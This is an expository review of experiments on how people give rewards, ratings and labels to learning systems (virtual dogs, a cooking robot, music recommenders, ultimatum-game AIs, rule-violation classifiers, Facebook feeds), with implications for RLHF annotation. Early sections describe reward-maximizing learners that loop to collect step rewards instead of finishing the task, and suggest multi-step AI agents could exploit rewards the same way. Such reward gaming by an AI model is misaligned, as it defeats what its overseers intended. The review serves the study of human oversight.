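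Many people didn't follow the correct-step pattern exactly. Sixteen of them rewarded nearly any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could collect rewards by walking back and forth. Most of the 16 had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had probably understood it. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that only one participant's feedback followed the pattern that would suit a reward-maximizing dog.

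### Watching a learner and understanding it

A teacher could reasonably start with the wrong idea of a learner and correct it after seeing how the learner responds. Ho and colleagues tested this in three further experiments, in each of which 180 people taught virtual learners that actually responded to feedback. Some learners treated rewards as signals and others maximized them. Participants had ten rounds to teach their learner and expected a bonus that depended on its performance.

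Participants taught the signal-reading learners the whole task. The reward-maximizing learners generally learned to stay on the path but often failed to go into the house, because they could collect more reward by staying outside. They were capable of learning the whole task, since a simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the house, and punished steps into the garden or backward along the path, succeeded with every kind of learner in the same number of rounds.

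The human teachers didn't reduce their rewards for the intermediate steps when the learner began to exploit them. In one experiment, they gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the rewards. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy whom participants had to keep off a white carpet.

In another experiment, the researchers scripted a dog to improve over several rounds regardless of the feedback it received, and 37 people rated its ability after each round. They were paying attention, since their ratings followed its true ability very closely, with an average correlation of 0.95. But they also wrongly believed that they were training it. When they rated how responsive the dog was to feedback on a five-point scale, nobody chose the lowest option, and the average was about 3.5.

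These people could see how well the learner was doing but could not tell whether their own feedback was the reason, a difficulty that chatbot users share.

The loops don't carry over directly to ordinary RLHF, because the language model usually gets one score for a whole answer and can't increase it by returning to an earlier point. Loops are more plausible for software agents that take many steps and receive a reward for each sign of progress. An annotator who approved every sensible-looking step would give the same kind of feedback as the people who rewarded every step onto the path.

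### Rewards for what the learner should do next

Teachers may also intend a reward for a different action from the one the algorithm applies it to. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action from rewards.

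Participants could send a positive or negative message at any time, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, and the algorithm applied each one to what had just happened, regardless of which object the person had clicked.

Many people used the object messages to guide Sophie's next action. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, when Sophie had done nothing useful with it. They apparently wanted her to pick it up next. For eight people, fewer than half of the object messages were about the last object she had used. The algorithm therefore credited some rewards to Sophie's previous action, which could be the wrong one.

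About 70% of the messages were positive, and most participants favored positive messages even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that participants may also have sent fewer negative messages because these produced no visible reaction and so seemed not to work.

Unlike Ho and colleagues' teachers, these participants changed how they taught. Many tried object messages early on, correctly noticed that they "did not seem to be working," and gave them up. Others realized that Sophie improved in jumps after a restart, and they began giving more rewards. Their observation fairly described how Q-learning looks from outside, but extra rewards would have helped the algorithm more early on. All but one participant eventually taught her to bake the cake.

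The contrast may arise because finding that a button has no special effect is easier than realizing that praise has the wrong effect, especially when praising good behavior feels natural. The groups also differed. Participants in the kitchen study rated their machine learning experience at an average of 3.7 out of 7, which the researchers considered above average.

In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) also modified the robot, Sophie, to suit its teachers by letting them guide what it did next. A second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*, also recommends showing teachers what the learner intends to do, for example through the direction of its gaze.

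### Asking people which feedback would work

The experiments with dogs and robots measured people's expectations indirectly, through their behavior. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues measured expectations more directly. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that chose from more than 36,000 songs. A listener started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs, commenting that a song was too mellow, or adding rules such as a strong preference for garage rock.

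The 62 participants were 18 to 35 years old, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science. The researchers assigned them at random to one of two tutorials. One lasted 15 minutes and covered how to use the service. The other lasted 30 minutes, covered the same material, and also explained how the recommender worked, including how it measured the similarity of artists by comparing the words people used to describe them. Both groups had the same amount of hands-on practice.

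Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as getting the station to play more music by artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. These questions mainly tested whether people could predict the direction of their feedback's effect, rather than its size or scope.

Each correct answer counted as +1 and each wrong one as −1, multiplied by a confidence value from 1 to 4 that reflected how many options the person could rule out. Total scores could range from −24 to +24, the scores for getting every answer wrong or right with a confidence of 4. Someone who answered everything correctly with a confidence of 2 would score +12.

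The participants used AuPair on their own over the next five days, with instructions to spend at least two hours on it. They then answered the questions again, without having learned which answers had been right. The group with the longer tutorial scored higher both times (p = 0.004 on the first day and p < 0.001 on the fifth). The published test statistics imply gaps of roughly 0.8 and 1.0 standard deviations, which are large for an extra 15 minutes of teaching. The gaps remained when the researchers ignored confidence and counted only right and wrong answers.

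Neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days, so the gap remained, even though the listeners could change their stations and hear the results. But the group with the short tutorial became more confident that they understood the system. Their average rating rose from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25 on the last, when they were about as confident as the better-informed group, which averaged 5.3.

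This is good evidence that people can learn to predict the effects of their feedback on a recommender, and that experience alone may not teach them. However, the researchers designed the longer tutorial by going through each way a user could interact with AuPair and explaining the response. The questions covered the same kinds of interaction, so the scores may partly measure how well participants remembered the tutorial. Still, they remembered it for five days, and remembering how a system responds is a good way to predict what it will do.

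### Did better predictions lead to better music?

The tutorial group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists (p = 0.129), and people with higher final scores were not significantly more satisfied either. With 62 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Satisfaction also depended on the music available, and some listeners complained that the library lacked what they wanted.

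Kulesza and colleagues put more weight on how much each person's score improved between the first and last day. People who improved more were somewhat more likely to say that adjusting the system had been worth the effort (p = 0.041), and they spent less time adjusting it. They were also somewhat more satisfied with their playlists. The abstract calls the link with satisfaction significant, but its p-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and improvement accounted for only 6% of the variation in satisfaction.

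The link would be weaker evidence than the tutorial result even if it were larger. Tutorials were assigned at random, so other differences between people should roughly balance out between the groups, and the tutorial is the most likely reason for the gap in scores. Improvement was not assigned at random, so the link could have other explanations. A person who liked her station might have attended more closely to how it worked and so learned more, or an interest in music technology might have raised both her score and her satisfaction. Some people's scores probably also rose just because they had guessed badly on the first day.

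The researchers considered whether adjusting the station had improved people's understanding, rather than the reverse. They argue against this because people who made more adjustments improved more only in the group with the longer tutorial (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.01 in the other group). This is a reasonable argument, but with groups of 30 and 32 people, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

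The study is therefore much stronger evidence that teaching people about a system improves their predictions than that better predictions improve the system. Satisfaction is also a limited measure of oversight quality. Although a listener is the right judge of her own radio station, a chatbot user can be satisfied with a wrong or flattering answer.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a smaller follow-up, tested how much explanation people need by giving 17 people explanations of a different music recommender that varied in accuracy and completeness. People who received the most accurate and complete explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding. Most people who received a medium level of detail scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that level to work best. Very simplified explanations demanded more mental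 effort and reduced users' trust in the system. With only a few people in each group, these results are suggestive at best.

### Novices and neural networks

AuPair's controls had fairly predictable effects because a listener could name the quality she wanted more of. The effects of teaching a neural network by example are harder to predict. In *How do People Train a Machine?*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021) had 12 people train a network to recognize sketches, adding drawings one at a time while thinking aloud. The participants used quite different strategies, which affected how well the network performed.

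The order of the drawings affected what the system learned, particularly near the beginning. This is hard for novices to anticipate, since they would naturally assume that the same examples teach the same lesson in any order. Making simple changes to a drawing helped people understand what the system was responding to, but some inherent properties of deep neural networks confused them. The study had twelve participants, which is enough to reveal kinds of misunderstanding but too few to estimate how common each one is.

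The sketch network resembles a language model more than a grid with nine squares does, because it learns its own features, which its teachers cannot see directly. But they could draw a new sketch and immediately see how the network classified it. *Exploring people's testing strategies in ML-based image classification* (Sanchez, Kalamara and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of testing. Annotators who compare chatbot answers usually have no trained model to test until long after they submit their labels.

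### When many people teach and the result comes later

In nearly all these experiments, one person taught one learner and saw its next action within seconds. Developers of language models combine labels from many people and may train on them weeks later. These differences reduce some of the problems and worsen others.

Comparing two answers should reduce the problem that MacGlashan and colleagues found, because the rater judges the answers against each other and relies less on her memory of how the model used to behave. A rater giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down has no second answer to compare against, so a person used to a poor chatbot might approve an answer that a person used to a better one would reject, even if they agreed about its quality. In a pooled dataset, their labels would look like a disagreement about the answer.

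Delay also weakens the case for COACH. The robot in the demonstration received feedback about what it had done a fifth of a second earlier, so its behavior had hardly changed by the time the feedback arrived. If a trainer praised the dog's detour at a stage when the dog still crossed the green squares, but the praise took effect only after the dog had learned the shortest route, COACH would make the detour more likely and the dog's behavior worse. A developer who treated language-model feedback as a comparison with current behavior would have to record which version of the model each person had judged, and ideally what that person was used to.

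People may also stop commenting on behavior that a system has already learned. MacGlashan and colleagues mention an agent from 2001 that learned how to behave in an online chat room from several users' feedback. Its developers reported difficulties as that feedback declined. Under COACH, a lack of feedback is harmless because it leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. But if developers retrain a model on the latest batch of ratings, behavior that everyone takes for granted may hardly appear in the data.

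Collaboration might make up for some of what individual teachers miss. *Studying Collaborative Interactive Machine Teaching in Image Classification* followed ten people in three teams that competed over nine days to build an image classifier. Discussions with the participants suggested that collaborating had helped them revise their teaching strategies. These teams shared a goal and could see the model they were training, whereas annotators who work separately have no common model to inspect and often cannot discuss their work with each other.

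Of the approaches tested here, a tutorial depends least on quick results, because people learn how the system responds before they give any feedback. But AuPair's designers could tell listeners what each control did because they had built the controls on known rules. A language model's developer can warn annotators that training may reward accidental differences between answers, but often cannot tell them which ones.

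## Experiments that vary what people know about the use of their answers

Some experiments test whether people answer differently when they are told something about how their answers will be used. Researchers give everyone the same task, tell only some people, chosen at random, about the use, and compare the answers. Because the choice is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the information.

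### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, the proposer suggests how to split a sum of money between two players, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. A rejection costs the responder money, so it is probably a more serious choice than a click on a rating button.

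*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports experiments in which people played online as responders. The analysis of the first experiment included 213 people. Each received 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The 110 people in the training group learned at the start that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them on every round. The 103 people in the control group were also told about the later session, but not about any training.

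The training group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3; p = 0.01). The published test statistic implies a modest gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups accepted fair offers equally often, and people treated offers from the AI much like offers from other people.

Participants might have rejected unfair offers for their own benefit. Each person's bonus was 5% of what she earned in one randomly chosen round, so if every amount came up equally often, rejecting all the unfair offers cost her only about 5 cents on average. The later session paid 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could earn her an extra 45 cents.

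To test this, the second experiment added a group of 107 people whose AI would face only other people. Another 127 people expected to face their own AI, and 101 were in a control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.69 standard deviations for those training an AI for others and 0.62 for those training one for themselves. The two training groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.69). Both also accepted slightly fewer fair offers, mainly because they were less willing to take $4.

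People rejected money to train an AI they would never meet, so direct personal gain can't explain their choice. Treiman and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted AI to be fair, but may also have expected others to return the favor. The size of the effect is uncertain because it was much larger in the second experiment, even among people given the same instructions as the first training group.

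### A belief about training that nobody checked

The researchers didn't tell participants what the training would involve. This is the main limit on what the experiments show about foresight, because the same rejection could make an AI's offers better or worse, depending on how the AI is trained.

Suppose an AI proposer splitting $10 tries to keep as much money as possible, and in its data 80% of people accept $3 and everyone accepts $5. Offering $3 earns it an average of 0.8 × $7 = $5.60, while offering $5 earns it $5, so it offers $3. If the acceptance rate for $3 falls to 60%, that offer earns an average of only $4.20, and the AI switches to $5. In this case, rejecting unfair offers makes the AI fairer.

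But Treiman and colleagues point out that the AI could have had other goals, such as minimizing the participant's reward. A rejected $2 offer would achieve that goal, because the participant would get nothing. The more often people rejected $2, the more reason that AI would have to offer it again.

The participants therefore acted on a belief they couldn't check about what their answers would do. The paper doesn't report the later session, which was mainly meant to give people a reason to care about the AI. Treiman and colleagues expect that people who knew the AI's goal would adapt to it, for example by punishing a profit-seeking AI more, but they didn't test this in these experiments.

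### Did people think about the effect at all?

The same team reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again rejected more unfair offers when they believed they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit directly.

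The researchers then invited participants to play again, telling them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the sessions were two or three days apart and that the first lasted only about five minutes. The researchers also removed the webcam icon, in case it made people feel watched, but the training group still gave up money.

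TRIADS, the Washington University institute that helped fund the research, describes another version of the experiment in which no participant would ever face the trained AI. The results were very similar.

These later findings make it less likely that people were working out the consequences of their answers. Someone who rejects $2 only to get better offers from an AI has no reason to reject it when nobody will receive those offers, or when no training is happening. The researchers think people kept rejecting low offers out of habit. Some people may also care how an AI behaves even if nobody encounters it, or the mention of training may have prompted them to play in the way they thought was right.

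Kool has suggested both kinds of explanation. He told TRIADS that people in the first experiment realized it was worth giving up a little money for a later gain. He said of the 2024 paper, in an interview with WashU, "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences." The researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to separate intuition from deliberation by having people train an AI to respond to offers. In a later session, either they or other participants would make offers to the AI. People who would face the AI themselves could earn the most by accepting unfair offers, because they would get money immediately and train the AI to accept low offers from them later. Across three experiments, people still rejected unfair offers.

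Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. *Cognitive Reflection Predicts the Acceptance of Unfair Ultimatum Game Offers* (2015) is consistent with this, since it links accepting unfair offers to a tendency to question one's first impulse. But a person could decide, after careful thought, that an AI should refuse unfair offers even if this costs her money. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people weren't just maximizing their earnings than that they relied on intuition.

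The most relevant finding for language models is that people may answer differently just because they know they are training an AI. Paid annotators nearly always know they are, so their labels may reflect how they think a model should behave rather than what they would choose for themselves. Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer wants to learn. Treiman gave Government Technology the example of people who drive unusually carefully because they are training a self-driving car. The car might learn to drive perfectly, which could be dangerous in a city like St. Louis, where other drivers often run short yellow lights.

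### A music player that chose songs at random

People in the ultimatum game studies were told that training would happen but not how. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) also varied what they told people about the algorithm. Three of the researchers had earlier developed the formal model of strategic users, including the example of the viewer who hides her taste in comedy.

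The researchers built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. The analysis covered 657 participants, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. The player chose songs at random whatever people clicked, so any difference in behavior between the groups was not a reaction to better or worse recommendations.

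The instructions varied in two ways. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the purpose of the study was to find out what music the general population likes. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest were told nothing new and continued to use the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora.

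The table shows how each instruction changed behavior in the second session. The first two rows compare participants with those who heard nothing new about the algorithm, and the third compares those who expected recommendations with those who did not.

| What participants heard | Songs liked or disliked | Average listening time per song | Variation in listening time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes count more | 2.9 more | No significant change | Smaller (p = 0.06) |
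| Listening time counts more | 3.0 fewer | No significant change | Larger (p = 0.06) |
| You will get recommendations | 3.6 more | Shorter (p = 0.006) | Smaller (p < 0.001) |

People who were told that likes and dislikes counted more rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time counted more. The evidence that people also changed how long they listened is weaker. Someone using listening time to signal her preferences might stay longer on songs she wanted more of and leave others sooner, which would make her listening times vary more without changing the average. The variation did increase, but not significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

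Listening time may also be harder to control than a button press, which takes only a moment. Someone who wants to show interest in a song she dislikes has to keep listening to it.

People can give more ratings without being less honest. A listener who enjoys 12 songs might normally bother to rate only six of them, but rate all 12 when she thinks it matters. Her ratings would be just as truthful and more complete. However, a developer who compared her with a listener who rated only six could wrongly conclude that she enjoyed the music more.

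Some listeners did give false ratings. One reported hating a Blink-182 song but giving it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing similar bands, explaining, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm." The listener loved the band and punk music, so the thumbs-up would have been useful to a recommender that learned about artists and genres, but false information for one that learned about individual songs. The player was choosing songs at random, so the thumbs-up had no effect on what it played next.

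### How common is strategic feedback?

Boutilier and colleagues expected strategic behavior to be fairly limited among users of recommender systems. The music experiment is evidence against this if "strategic" includes any attempt to influence future recommendations. The instructions about likes and listening time changed how often people used the rating buttons, both for people under 35 and for older people, and for both frequent and infrequent users of music services.

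The prospect of recommendations led participants who used music services more than once a week to rate 4.7 more songs. Less frequent users, who probably had less to gain from recommendations, rated 1.5 more. A user whose feedback helps train a chatbot for everyone is closer to the participants who heard that the study was about the general population's taste. Those participants rated fewer songs than the ones who expected their own recommendations, so people may put less effort into feedback for pooled training. But what those participants heard about likes and listening time still affected how many songs they rated.

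Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong evidence that the description of the algorithm had a larger effect on people who expected recommendations. This fits poorly with the idea that people were planning ahead, because if they had responded to the description in order to get better recommendations, it should have mattered more to those who expected to receive them. Cen and colleagues suggest that people already believed likes were the best way to influence a recommender, and so used them more whenever they had an incentive.

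Another possibility is that people were trying to do what the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain all the results. People who heard about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes, although their instructions mentioned neither. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on other controls, such as pause, although the researchers hadn't said they were recording those clicks. These are good arguments against simple obedience, but a cooperative participant could easily infer that likes mattered less if listening time mattered more.

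Average differences don't show how many people were acting strategically, and the survey after the experiment gives only a rough idea. In it, 53% said they had "probably" or "definitely" changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. Some of them had heard nothing new about the algorithm and expected no recommendations, so they may have just been getting used to the player.

Participants also answered a separate question about whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it in everyday life. ChatGPT classified 47% of the written answers as definitely strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% is an average over ten sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the classification was unstable. The question gave examples of strategic behavior, which may have encouraged people to report it.

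Boutilier and colleagues could still be right under their narrower definition, which counts behavior as strategic only if the user is working against the system. Many listeners were trying to help the recommender learn their preferences. Others were less cooperative, including one who reported liking and disliking the wrong things on YouTube to be "purposefully unpredictable." The experiment told people which signals the algorithm used, which made planning unusually easy. It shows that many people will use such information, but not how often they would work it out for themselves.

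### Labeling facts and judging rule violations

A label can also depend on its intended use when nobody is trying to influence a model. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) studied labels for systems that decide whether someone has broken a rule. A developer could ask people whether a photo shows a violation, or ask them whether certain facts are present and let software apply the rule. The two methods would give the same results if people judged the facts the same way in both.

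The researchers wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rule about dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled 2,000 photos or comments, with 20 people labeling each item in each condition.

In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a yes to any feature as a judgment that the item broke the rule. In the rule condition, people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

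The factual questions produced more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to report the feature when judging the rule. So the gap probably doesn't come only from the software counting one yes out of three as a violation.

The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labelers disagreed with the rest, the share rose to 63%. Up to about 5% of items could show a significant difference by chance alone in this kind of test, so the comment figure is weak evidence about any particular comment. However, with only 20 people per condition, the test could detect only large differences on a single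 item.

### How the question makes a model harsher

Suppose 20 people are shown a photo of a medium-sized dog and asked whether the dog is large, and 12 say yes. Another 20 are asked whether the same dog breaks a building's rule against large dogs, and only eight say yes. A model trained on the factual answers will estimate a 60% chance that similar dogs break the rule, while a model trained on the direct judgments will estimate 40%. If the building bans every dog with a score above 50%, it will ban these dogs only if it uses the first model.

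Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text models on both kinds of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. On average, the loss of accuracy was comparable to the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, changing the labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. These comment results varied considerably between training runs.

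The test used direct judgments as the correct answers, which gave the models trained on direct judgments an advantage. That choice makes sense if the aim is to reproduce how people enforce a rule, but it doesn't show that people enforce it well. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should judge a violation by establishing the facts first or by reaching a verdict and then justifying it.

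The researchers suggest that people may be more lenient when judging violations because a mistake could harm someone. Suppose a labeler thinks there is a 60% chance that a dog counts as large. If both mistakes are equally bad, she should say the dog is large. But if wrongly banning a dog is twice as bad as wrongly admitting one, she should report a violation only when the chance is above two in three. With the same 60% estimate, she would therefore answer yes when asked whether the dog is large and no when asked whether it breaks the rule. The researchers did not test this explanation.

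A labeler who doesn't know how her answer will be used can't make this adjustment, however careful she is. Her yes might help to ban a dog from a building, or it might help a photo library sort its pictures, where mistakes hardly matter. The record shows only her yes, not her 60%. If a developer later reuses the labels for a purpose nobody had foreseen, even a well-informed labeler could not have allowed for it.

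The developer could try to compensate by raising the threshold score for a ban from 50% to 70%. But the right threshold would differ from rule to rule, and the developer could find it only by asking some people to judge violations directly.

### Would knowing the use be enough?

In Zewe's MIT News article *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, Ghassemi, the study's senior researcher, said that people would label features differently if they knew the features would be used for a judgment. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because people in the rule condition knew the rule but also answered a different question. No group answered the factual questions while knowing that a single yes would count as a violation.

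The closest test was a third condition, in which people answered the factual questions with some information about the purpose, such as that the features would help to evaluate whether clothes could be worn in an office or school. Their labels still differed significantly from the direct judgments. The added information made no significant difference to the factual labels for meals and dogs, and for comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. A general description of the purpose may therefore not be enough. Labelers may need to know exactly what will happen if they answer yes, or to make the judgment themselves.

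This complicates Coyne's view that how a label will be used shouldn't affect a factual answer. His view holds for his example of a medication dosage, but "large" has no fixed standard, and people may reasonably set its boundary differently for different purposes.

Developers of language models could run into the same problem if they asked annotators whether an answer contains medical advice, then trained a chatbot to avoid every answer marked yes. Annotators might mark yes for harmless remarks about drinking water or getting more sleep, and the chatbot could become too cautious. An annotator who knew how the labels would be used could object to the rule or ask for a narrower category. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test language models that write answers, but their results on comments suggest that the effect could be smaller for text than for photos of meals.

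### Telling a changed label from a better one

Randomly varying what labelers know can show how much their labels depend on that knowledge. A developer can do this cheaply by having two groups label the same small sample of items under different instructions before collecting the full dataset. If the answers match closely, telling labelers more is unlikely to affect the quality of that dataset much. If they differ, the developer has to decide which answers suit the dataset's purpose, because the difference doesn't show which group gave better ones.

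To measure quality, researchers would need to train a model on each group's labels and compare the results against a standard chosen beforehand. They could compare the AIs' later offers in the ultimatum game, and ask listeners which of the music player's recommendations they preferred. Cen and colleagues leave open whether acting strategically makes users better off.

Testing whether accurate knowledge helps would also require varying the algorithm. A music player could learn from likes for half its listeners and from listening time for the other half. Within each half, some listeners would hear a true description of the algorithm and the rest a false one. If understanding the system improves feedback, listeners with a true description should get better recommendations. If both descriptions worked equally well, any benefit would probably come from making people pay more attention. A similar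 test with a language model would need groups of annotators and a separate reward model for each group, since one annotator's labels would change a shared model too little to measure.

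## Interviews and surveys of users and paid annotators

The listeners in the music experiment were told which signals the player was supposed to use. Outside an experiment, people usually have to guess, and researchers have interviewed them about their guesses. A folk theory is an informal belief about how an algorithm works, built from experience and hearsay. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves and why. In practice, the two overlap a good deal.

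Many of these interviews are about social media feeds or film recommendations, where a person's clicks change what she sees next. A chatbot user's thumbs-down may go into a dataset with many other people's ratings and change nothing she would notice. Feed users should therefore find it easier to learn what their feedback does, so their mistakes suggest that chatbot users would also struggle to predict the effects of their ratings.

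### Getting people to describe an algorithm

Few people have had to put their ideas about an algorithm into words, so researchers rarely rely on asking them directly. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, then used two more surveys of about 1,500 people each to group the metaphors into underlying theories. Metaphors work well with large samples, but someone who compares a feed to a river, for example, hasn't said what she thinks a particular click will do.

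DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), used a slower method with 28 people aged 19 to 25. Each talked about the platform they posted on most (Facebook, Instagram or Twitter). The interviewer asked about their posts and who they thought had seen them, and noted every factor the participant believed influenced the algorithm. The interviewer then wrote each factor on a card and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform chose an audience for their posts. Finally, the participant got extra cards with factors from earlier research, such as location or time of posting, and could rearrange everything.

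Many participants changed their theories during the interview. One, who claimed to understand only 10% to 20% of how Facebook's feed works, included three times as many factors after seeing the extra cards. Another stated a theory as fact but called parts of it guesses when the interviewer pressed. DeVito and colleagues classified 17 of the 28 theories as malleable and eight as rigid, and could not classify the other three. Participants can therefore form part of a theory during the interview, and a survey with fixed options could easily record a passing guess as a firm belief.

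Nearly nine in ten participants drew on their own experience of the platform, and half combined it with what they had heard from friends or the media. One had noticed that his brother's Instagram recommendations were a mixture of cats and wrestling, and traced the wrestling to a single post the brother had liked long before. Another concluded that a post's content must be an important factor in the Facebook feed, because Facebook had a button for seeing less content like a given post.

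People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations, which may be a bad sign because others had little chance to correct them. But DeVito and colleagues had no accurate description of the platforms to compare with the theories, and said so when participants asked whether they were right. The study is therefore good evidence about where beliefs come from, but it doesn't test whether they are true.

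### Blaming a friend for what the algorithm did

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, checked a very basic belief. They recruited 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas to roughly match the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. They asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had published a post for all her friends, then asked whether it would appear in their own feed.

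Twenty-five of the 40 participants did not know that Facebook left anything out. When they missed a friend's post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or hadn't visited often enough. The researchers then showed participants FeedVis, a tool that displayed all their friends' recent posts next to the ones that had appeared in their feeds. Some discovered that friends they thought had stopped posting or left Facebook were still posting. Others had taken the silence personally, including the woman quoted in the paper's title.

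FeedVis tested the belief that the feed was complete against data from Facebook's own programming interface. When the researchers checked that data by picking random posts from the "shown" column, participants nearly always remembered seeing them. The belief was clearly wrong. But FeedVis could not show why Facebook had hidden a given post, so it could not test anyone's theory of how the ranking worked.

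The 15 people who already knew about the filtering used Facebook an average of 27 times a day, compared with 7 for the others. All of them posted, and all had used settings to adjust their feeds. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group also knew about it, helped by statistics that showed how many people each post had reached. Length of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with a system to learn about it, not just be exposed to it. That fits the internet radio study, in which five days of use didn't improve listeners' predictions. But awareness could also lead to engagement, since anyone who suspects a filter has a reason to look for its settings.

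More people may know about the filter by now, but knowing that it exists doesn't mean understanding how it works. A 2018 Pew Research Center survey, summarized in the Benton Institute's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works*, found that 53% of US adults who use Facebook said they did not understand why it shows them some posts and not others. That figure doesn't show how many of the rest understood it correctly.

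### Ten theories and two ways to act

A later paper by Eslami's team sorted the beliefs of 40 Facebook users into ten folk theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists them all. The table gives five, along with what a user who believed each one might do to see more of her cousin's posts.

| Theory | What the user believes | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more she interacts with someone, the more of their posts she sees | Like the cousin's posts and comment on them |
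| Control panel | Her settings, and the things she has hidden, shape her feed | Change the settings |
| Global popularity | Posts spread when many people like them and comment | Little, unless other people join in |
| Randomness | Facebook picks a random share of each friend's posts | Nothing |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is powerful, perceptive and impossible to understand | Nothing obvious |

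People can have many ideas about an algorithm without being able to say what their own feedback would change. When the researchers asked how they would change their feeds, participants used only the first two theories, and eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it. One of the eight, asked how she would get a cousin's story to appear, said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

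Users who had a usable theory sometimes gave feedback that would be hard for a developer to interpret. One user enjoyed certain posts but didn't want to hear about their subject all the time, so they liked the posts and then hid them. That makes sense if a like is both a message to a friend and an instruction to an algorithm, but a training process that treats each click as a report of taste would get contradictory data.

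Eslami and colleagues also emailed their participants two to six months after the FeedVis sessions, and 30 replied. Of these, 25 said they had changed how they used Facebook, and ten had changed how they interacted with friends to influence their feeds. Some became more selective about liking posts because a like would affect what they saw later, while others liked more posts so that a friend would not disappear from their feed. A developer who compared likes from before and after the sessions would see changes in both directions, even though what people enjoyed had not changed.

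The ten people gave strategic feedback outside the laboratory after learning little more than that a filter existed. The evidence is weaker than in the music experiment because they described their own behavior by email, there was no comparison group, and the researchers' question gave liking more posts as an example of a possible change. Nobody measured whether the new habits had the intended effect.

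### A false theory can still be useful

DeVito and colleagues argue that people judge a folk theory mostly by whether it helps them get what they want. One participant, a student from India, wanted friends at home to see his or her life in America. The student came to believe that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post on Instagram, started using them, and got more attention from the right people. The theory may overstate the role of hashtags, but the student had no need to check because using them seemed to work.

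Quartz mentions an older example from research on home heating. Some people think of a thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a set temperature, which is roughly correct. Others think of it as a tap that releases more heat at higher settings. People in the second group are wrong about the device, but in some cases they use less energy.

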